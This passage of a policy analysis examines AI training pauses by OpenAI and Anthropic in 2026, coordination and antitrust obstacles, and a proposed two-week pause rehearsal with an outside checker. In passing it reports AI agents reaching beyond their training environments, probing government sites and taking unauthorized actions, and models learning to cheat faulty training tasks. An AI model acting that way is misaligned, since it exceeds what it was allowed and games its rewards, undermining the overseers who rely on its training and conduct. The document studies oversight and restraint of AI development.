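| **OpenAI, September** | An agent had reached beyond its training environment | Training and testing of the most capable models | 11 days, by its account | None known | Unclear |
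| **Anthropic, November** | No incident | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Evaluators working inside the company | Not yet known |

The April pause is the least known. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing well. If a task is faulty, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month, found faults in more than 10 percent of the tasks, and reinstated the faulty ones only after staff had fixed them. Training continued, but this is a good example of a pause used for neglected work.

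OpenAI's summer pause partly followed a rule the company had written in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development as well as before release once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

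Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. SmarterX quotes Altman as saying that the pause "impacts further-out releases" and that new models would still ship soon. By 11 September, OpenAI had launched Astra, five weeks after saying the model might be critically dangerous.

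Anthropic revealed at the end of August that it had also paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of that training had resumed and that both companies were slowing parts of their work, "but neither is stopping".

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 25 September it announced that it had halted training of its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days. Accounts differ on when it began. The Korea Herald places the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer, while SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an automated summary of a report in The Verge,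 says that training had been stopped since 20 September. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI stopped this training for five days without the public noticing, and could presumably have restarted it without the public noticing either.

Anthropic's November delay was the first of these pauses to affect pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company's chief executive announced several voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. It has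 also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

The pretraining delay is a moratorium in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic suspended a defined activity until January and said what would lead it to extend the suspension. Amodei nonetheless calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay.

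### What September took from August

OpenAI's two pauses offer a first look at whether measures developed during one pause are reused in another. The August pause produced a monitoring system and a rule for when to pause again. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI had also worked out how to restart, by examining each kind of work separately and letting it resume only under the new controls.

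It is unclear whether the safeguards OpenAI announced in August played a part in the September halt. An alert from the new system may have revealed the problem, or somebody may have found it another way. OpenAI may have halted so much because it had become more willing to stop, or because its new controls, which were meant to let staff stop one activity at a time, had not worked well enough to rely on. The safeguards did not prevent another agent from reaching beyond its environment a few weeks after the announcement.

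OpenAI stopped again, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that the company expects to "hit pause" in future. The second halt was probably easier to order, because a company that has stopped once knows which teams to call and what a restart involves. But the second halt came within weeks of the first, under the same executives. Like Peysakhovich and Rand's experiments, it is weak evidence that the habit will last.

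A smaller pause shows more clearly how a company can learn from one. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving some employees access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests, which it can use on every later model.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

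Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination that others can verify. All five pauses were of the first kind. Both companies stopped some training during the same summer, but neither is known to have arranged this with the other, so the timing is not evidence of coordination.

Executives have tried to move towards the second kind. The July letter asking the US government to build the capacity for pacing came from employees, but Amodei signed it and both companies endorsed it within hours, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September Altman had talked at a staff meeting about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

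Amodei's September essay appeared the next day and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the summer's incidents suggested that more capable models with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research and proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

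In a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. The chipmaker Nvidia publicly dissented. Agreeing on terms then proved harder than agreeing in principle. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported in the autumn that Altman had taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The article predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get every developer to accept one.

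Antitrust law is another obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that it might prevent a coordinated pause. The legal concern is understandable, since the same calculation shows when a joint pause is stable and when a cartel is. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

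On 18 September, less than a week after Altman's reply to Amodei, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Even if the suit fails, company lawyers now have a reason to advise executives against discussing restraint with rivals. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A company takes much less legal risk by pausing alone, but that kind of pause is the hardest to sustain.

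### When a government asks

A government stopped a company only once in 2026, on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October, argues that the government now licenses advanced models in practice, although the president's executive order disclaims a licensing requirement.

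The withdrawal lasted 19 days and affected people's access to finished models, not the training of new ones. It showed that officials could act quickly when they had a legal tool. But the tool was designed to control exports, and developers had not agreed beforehand on what would trigger it. Such an arrangement depends heavily on the administration in office, as do the federal rules on gain-of-function research.

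Officials had less success with a request for a pause. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, where their models had found weaknesses. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against misuse. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

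Refusing to pause may have been right, since defenders need to know about weaknesses before attackers find them. But the two episodes suggest that a company that readily pauses on its own judgement may not pause on someone else's. The companies did at least respond together, and their agreement to keep the findings restricted is a small example of coordinated restraint.

### The five tests

| Test | A company stopping itself | Companies stopping together |
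|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Executives can stop work, and can restart it | No joint body |
| **Sight** | Better monitoring, and some outside evaluators | Rivals mostly rely on announcements |
| **Limits** | Some written rules, with the company judging when to resume | Proposals only |
| **Reach** | Not applicable | Two companies have paused, separately |
| **Reuse** | OpenAI stopped twice in one summer and autumn | None |

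Company insiders have authority over these pauses. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. An evaluator invited by the company can report a broken promise but cannot impose a penalty.

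Reporting still has some value. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data and interview its staff. METR then published an estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The finding was unflattering for a company calling for a slowdown, and outsiders could hardly have produced it without access.

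Self-reporting is less reliable. Nolan (2026) found in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet about another incident for weeks. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. If a company secretly resumed training during a joint pause, its rivals might not know until it released a better model. In the repeated game, the lag *k* would then be several months, long enough to make cheating attractive even to fairly patient players.

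The companies have set clearer rules for stopping than for restarting. OpenAI's 30-minute rule specifies what should happen and who should do it. But the September halt was to end when OpenAI felt confident, and the November delay will end when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety. No outsider could tell whether either condition had been met. The 14-day wait is more precise, but Anthropic decides which models count, and the wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

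Shared limits are at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

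In early September, Nolan described Anthropic as only the second leading laboratory to disclose a training pause. Governments have not spread the practice much further. The United States and China agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, but President Trump told reporters that his country would not be "putting on brakes".

Joint restraint among AI companies would score perhaps 1 on the ten-point scale used for the historical cases, with that point awarded for the evaluators. The lowest historical score was 2, for atmospheric geoengineering. The AI score is low partly because these efforts are new. But within four months of the start of the recombinant DNA pause, biologists had a shared list of experiments to avoid and a date for reviewing it, while AI companies still have no such list or review date.

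### Growing ability or good publicity

People who see the pauses as progress can point to a trend toward acting earlier. The summer pauses followed incidents, and a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI asked that next time companies act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". Anthropic did so with its November delay, which was also longer than OpenAI's main training pause that summer and affected an earlier stage of training. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In her view, pacing means that laboratories take however long they need to meet reasonable safety standards.

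The companies also gave up time and computing power. OpenAI says its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The monitoring will continue after training resumes. Reuters reported that in late September OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October because the model did badly in safety tests. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a company's lead.

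Sceptics reply that these pauses are short, that the companies mostly report on themselves, and that restraint serves their interests. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay 11 days after the listing, and its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it may have had other uses for idle chips. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the safety rules Amodei favours would burden Anthropic's competitors.

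This doesn't prove bad faith, since a one-day rise in the share price could have several causes and a company can be sincere about a policy that also helps it. If investors do reward caution, companies are less tempted to race and joint restraint should be easier. But in that case the pauses are weak evidence of what these companies would do when caution would lose them money, which is when restraint matters most.

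The depth of the November delay, in Downs and colleagues' sense, is also hard to judge, because only Anthropic knows whether it would have been ready to start pretraining that month. METR's estimate helps put the delay in proportion. If a company develops AI twice as fast as a year ago and stops completely for six weeks, it will still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did before. Anthropic has delayed only one stage of one model, so its development has not stopped completely.

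Several critics who want more restraint accept that the companies are moving in the right direction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, Lifland thinks it would also require an international agreement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading company pulls others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that a company must race towards superintelligence to keep its lead, and considers even the best current practices badly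 inadequate.

The evidence partly supports the view that moratoria build capacity for restraint. Two companies have learned to interrupt their own work, and they have built monitoring and review procedures that they lacked in the spring. They have not shown that they can hold back while a rival goes ahead, because no pause has yet lasted long enough for either to lose its position. Anthropic's delay could be a better test in January. The company has promised to extend the delay if its safety work falls short, and by then a competitor may have released a stronger model.

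## Proposals for practising AI restraint, tested against the evidence

The AI companies that paused in 2026 each stopped alone and decided for themselves when to start again. Several proposals would prepare companies or governments to stop together. They range from a contract among companies to a treaty led by the United States and China.

### From a contract to a treaty

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes what companies should do if one of them finds that its model has a dangerous ability, such as developing biological weapons. Evaluators would test every frontier model. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it and any similar models, restrict access to similar models already on sale, and withhold related research. Other developers would then do the same with their own similar models. All of them would investigate, add safeguards, and resume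 only after reaching a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett don't specify the thresholds or which models count as similar.

They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over whom.

| Version | What binds a company | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each company |
| **Pausing agreement** | A contract with penalties | The other companies | The companies together |
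| **Mutual auditor** | Contracts with one auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| **Legal requirement** | Law | A regulator | The regulator, advised by the auditor |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least. Under a pausing agreement, a company could still break its promise and accept the penalty. They find the mutual auditor the most promising version, though companies might hesitate to give one organisation so much power. Three years after their paper, evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies, but none of them can order a halt. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 percent thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so the obstacle was probably not a lack of agreement in principle.

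Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for building the ability to restrain AI before deciding whether to use it. In one example, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Rushing ahead while the rival goes slowly therefore adds 40 percentage points of risk. A country that expects its rival to go slowly should do the same if it values a future led by the rival at more than about 11 percent of one it leads itself. This assumes that extinction is worth nothing and that going slowly, if humanity survives, leads to a future worth the average of those two.

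Carlsmith also estimates how long restraint would be worthwhile. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1 percent annual chance of some other catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a further year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of that size is easy to achieve for a few years but perhaps not for decades. He therefore rejects near-certain safety as a condition for resuming, and prefers checks at each new level of capability to a single long pause. If he is right, companies and governments need to practise approving work as well as stopping it.

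Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further and draft a treaty. A council led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and developers would need its approval to use more than 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored data centres, and inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak secrets. They do not expect governments to sign soon, so they propose building up to the treaty in stages. Governments could then test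 whether they can count and inspect chips before they have to rely on those checks.

Barnett, who also worked on the treaty draft, asks what could make such an agreement impossible by the time governments want it. He identifies 15 developments that would weaken governments' ability to restrain AI. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new methods that need far less computing power, and the creation or release of dangerous or autonomous models. Six more would be difficult to reverse. The four reversible ones are tampering with the monitoring of chips, the political influence of AI companies, refusal to accept inspectors, and weak enforcement.

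Practice could help most with the reversible problems. Inspectors can learn to catch tampering, and officials can get used to being inspected, but exercises cannot undo the discovery of a better algorithm. Barnett also points out that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI as to halt it, so people who disagree about how much restraint is desirable could support much of the same preparation.

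### How far the biology cases carry over

In October 2026 American public radio compared the AI slowdown with an earlier pause by biologists. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, describes a collective action problem in which "no one wants to slow down unless everyone does". This is an assurance game, the easier of the two games set out earlier. The next day, KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) presented the comparison as a lesson for AI. How much AI can learn from the biologists' pause depends on six differences between the fields.

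The small number of actors makes restraint in AI easier for now. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which only a few companies and governments can afford. In 1974 few laboratories could splice genes, but a much simpler method was already spreading. Better algorithms could similarly allow more actors to train AI models. According to estimates Barnett collects, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years at the lowest rate, or about three in two years at the highest.

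Far more money is at stake in AI. Biologists who held back in 1974 risked losing a discovery to somebody else, and the first big gene-splicing company did not yet exist. According to Alaga and Schuett, an AI developer that pauses might lose millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. None of the biology pauses tested whether people would give up profits on that scale. The moratoria on whaling and modified crops involved established industries, and both left less capacity than the recombinant DNA pause. Money also makes motives harder to judge. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) thinks that AI companies may be sincere about pacing, but that pacing would also help the leading ones by giving them time to deal with problems their own rapid progress has caused.

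American biologists depended on public funds, so NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withhold grants. AI companies raise their money privately, as did the fertility clinics that escaped federal control. The nearest substitute for grants is control over chips, which come from a few suppliers. Stanley Cohen's ring of DNA gave him similar leverage on a small scale. Governments could use chips to restrain far richer organisations, but they would first have to build most of the system for controlling them, whereas NIH already funded the scientists.

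A large data centre is easier to find than a test tube, but it is hard to tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An academic who cheated in 1974 had to publish to benefit, while an AI company can profit from an advance it keeps secret. A breach may also be impossible to undo. Barnett notes that the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government could never prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous one. AI development is therefore harder to observe today than biology research was in 1974, but it could become easier if chips reliably recorded how people used them.

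Rivalry between states mattered little to the biologists at Asilomar, none of whom made their restraint depend on what the Soviet Union did. American officials are much less likely to ignore China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. China has also been suspicious of the idea, calling pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Nuclear testing, where restraint took several rounds of pauses, is a better precedent here than any biology case.

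AI also develops much faster than biology did. Biologists wrote strict rules within two years and relaxed most of them over the next four, as evidence came in. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that passing a law may now take longer than building a new generation of models. By the time researchers had shown that one model was safe, its developer might have replaced it. But the speed also makes it easier to practise restraint, because researchers could learn the results of a two-week exercise within months and run another the same year, whereas gain-of-function research has had three pauses in 13 years.

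The 1974 pause is still a good model for replacing a halt with graded rules, because that step depends more on careful drafting than on the technology. But its participants had much less to gain by cheating than rich competitors do, so it is a poor guide to whether those competitors will hold back.

### Would stopping leave everyone worse off?

Leicht calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. His full argument is in another essay, *Press Play To Continue*. He thinks AI has developed in unusually favourable conditions. Progress depends on scarce chips, so no discovery has suddenly outpaced the available hardware. Several private companies lead the field, rather than one company or a government, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a long pause ruined the companies and their investors, someone else would eventually restart the work, perhaps in an authoritarian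 country or with methods that need fewer chips.

He also doubts that politicians would adopt the pause that safety advocates want. A domestic halt is easy to explain before an election, while a treaty takes years, and a single country that refused to sign could attract the displaced investment. Congress might therefore pass the domestic halt and leave the treaty for later.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a point-by-point reply, argues that a pause gives people time to improve the situation and does not reset everyone's position. It adds that fewer spare chips or a democratic lead would be little comfort if a race would end in extinction whoever won. The reply also predicts that American security officials would oppose a unilateral pause, or that the president would veto it or seek an international one. Leicht conceded that his essay had not developed the argument about resetting positions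 well, but maintained that an industry built on rapid investment would not survive a pause intact. He thought the prediction about officials was unreliable.

Leicht's argument has some historical support, since American restrictions moved research on in vitro fertilisation to private clinics and a mitochondrial replacement procedure to Mexico. But he is describing a pause long enough to drive away investors. OpenAI halted its most advanced training for 11 days in September 2026 and remained one of the leading companies. His argument therefore counts against a long halt by one country, but has little bearing on a two-week exercise.

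Leicht himself wants governments to prepare ways of slowing AI. He suggests limits on the computing power companies use to improve models, safety standards they must meet before continuing, and caps on how much progress they may make at a time. He expects that without such preparation, frightened politicians would "just shut down a lab or two". Small trials could show which of these tools work before politicians urgently need them.

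*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* raises a different danger, which is that a pause could make later progress more sudden and leave researchers less time to notice and correct what a new model is doing. Two weeks of stored-up ideas should not cause much of a jump, but a year's worth might. Organisers who lengthen a halt should therefore plan a gradual restart.

### Would anyone believe the next warning?

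Carlsmith warns that badly judged restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. An openly announced rehearsal should damage credibility less than a false alarm would, but it could still do some damage.

The formula for the value of a pause gives the largest loss a rehearsal could cause and still be worthwhile. That limit was 3 percentage points with the figures used there, which put the chance of a later danger at 10 percent. For someone who puts the chance at 50 percent for AI, the limit rises to 4.6 points. It can never exceed the gain from practice, which was 5 points, however likely or terrible the danger. People who are very worried about AI therefore have almost as much reason as anyone else to avoid exercises that the public might mistake for real alarms.

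Companies could also use a successful exercise to argue that they do not need regulation, as drug companies and medical organisations did with the voluntary moratoria on cloning. Organisers can reduce this risk by inviting officials to observe and by publishing whatever went wrong, though determined lobbyists could still make the argument.

### Too little and too late?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks slowing AI in the United States alone will achieve far too little. Lifland, writing for the group, says the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China insists on racing, Lifland says, American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing.

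The group's model predicts short delays from the measures under discussion. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. If every company did this from January 2027, AI that could fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks. Its six-week delay to pretraining would delay them by only two or three days, because other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty.

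On these estimates, the direct benefit of a two-week exercise would be close to zero, so it would have to be worthwhile as practice. Lifland gives that idea some support, since he welcomes the 14-day wait partly as a way to practise the technique. But four American companies could rehearse perfectly and still learn very little about inspecting Chinese data centres. Lifland's objection is therefore a good reason to bring in foreign participants early and not to count a domestic exercise as progress towards a treaty.

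*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* calls the idea of perhaps pausing later incoherent, and says that three years have already been spent on weak measures. This criticism would apply to rehearsals too. The developments Barnett describes as irreversible strengthen it, because algorithms will keep improving while companies practise. A rehearsal would be harmful if legislators treated it as a reason to wait. Otherwise, it would take little time away from work on a law or treaty, and might show legislators which rules inspectors can enforce.

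### A two-week rehearsal

In a hypothetical example, four leading AI companies halt one activity for 14 days, and an outside organisation checks that they have stopped. The numbers are arbitrary, and no company has agreed to such a pause.

**Scope.** The companies stop all reinforcement learning runs that use more than 1,000 chips to train unreleased models. A large run split into smaller ones counts as one run. Smaller experiments and services to customers continue. The recombinant DNA pause supports a narrow scope, since its organisers named particular kinds of experiment and nearly everyone complied. The 2026 gain-of-function policy shows the danger of a broad scope, because even people who want strict controls cannot tell what it will cover. Before the halt, each company and the checker separately decide whether 20 borderline cases would break the rule. If they disagree about many, they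 should rewrite the rule before the halt begins.

**Trigger.** At an unannounced time within a three-month window, the checker notifies the companies as if a model at one of them had failed a test for dangerous abilities. They then have 48 hours to stop. Everyone involved will have announced beforehand that the danger is imaginary. He Jiankui's case supports practising this step, because the foreign scientists who knew about the pregnancy had no obvious authority to report it to. An unannounced start also prevents companies from scheduling the halt for a fortnight when they had planned little training.

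A single **outside checker** signs a separate contract with each company, as in Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor version, and can inspect records of chip use and interview staff. Station inspections under the Antarctic Treaty are an encouraging precedent. Gene therapy is a warning, because NIH relied on researchers' own reports and did not learn of most serious adverse events promptly.

To test the checker, a second outside group plants eight harmless computing jobs that look like forbidden training, two at each company. If the checker finds six within three days, its success rate is 75 percent, but with so few attempts the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 97 percent. The lower end is just above the 32 percent chance of detection that deters cheating in Gan's example. If the checker found only five, the interval would start at about 24 percent, and the companies could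 not be confident that the checks would deter cheating. Real cheats would probably hide their work better, so the checker would likely catch a smaller share of them.

The contracts may violate antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett expect that companies can avoid this by signing separate agreements with a third party, though they say they are not experts. But American courts can treat matching contracts with one intermediary as an agreement among the competitors. The companies should therefore get written approval from the government before they start.

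**End condition.** The halt ends automatically at noon on the fourteenth day. Anyone who discovers a real danger can ask for another pause, but cannot extend the exercise. An early review date made the 1974 pause easier to accept. But the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research has run far beyond its planned 120 days. The checker spends the second week practising approval as well, as Carlsmith advises, by deciding whether an invented safety report would justify restarting a dangerous project.

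**Published review.** Within 60 days, the checker publishes how long each company took to stop, which breaches the checker missed, what the halt cost, and where people disagreed about the rules. The companies may add comments and remove security details but cannot veto the findings. The recombinant DNA committee gained authority by debating in public, while the committee that reviewed gain-of-function projects after 2017 disclosed too little for outsiders to judge its work.

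Six months later, the companies **repeat the exercise with two newcomers**, at least one of them Chinese. The newcomers first receive the full record of the original halt, because growing groups in Weber's experiments kept coordinating only when newcomers knew the group's history. France helped end the first pause in nuclear testing by staying out, and strengthened the second by joining. If a Chinese company will not take part, it could send observers.

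The organisers should write down in advance which results would count as failure, or they will be tempted to call any outcome a useful lesson.

| Feature | Result that would show the exercise taught nothing |
|---|---|
| **Scope** | Participants disagree about as many borderline cases afterwards as before |
| **Trigger** | The same four companies take as long to stop the second time |
| **Outside checker** | It misses the same kinds of planted breach in both exercises |
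| **End condition** | Companies still argue about when to restart, or the checker cannot reach a decision on the invented report |
| **Published review** | No company changes a procedure because of it within six months |
| **Repeat** | Newcomers reject the existing rules and everyone has to negotiate again from the beginning |

Even a good score on every row could be misleading if the company makes up the halted training at other times. Suppose it planned 400 units of training over eight weeks, including 100 during a two-week halt. If it stops for those two weeks but still completes 395 units by the end, it has given up only 5. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the depth is 5 units, not 100. The checker should therefore measure training over the whole eight weeks.

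A more demanding halt would be better evidence of how the companies would act in a crisis, but it would also be more likely to collapse, which could leave them less willing to cooperate. It seems wiser to begin with an easy halt and make later ones more demanding, as long as nobody presents the first success as proof that the companies would stop in a crisis.

As in Barrett and Dannenberg's practice rounds, companies' good behaviour in the exercise may not predict how they behave when more is at stake. The real test will come when one company discovers a dangerous capability and the others are close behind. If that company does not notify the checker, or its rivals keep training after they receive the notice, the good behaviour will not have carried over from the exercise.
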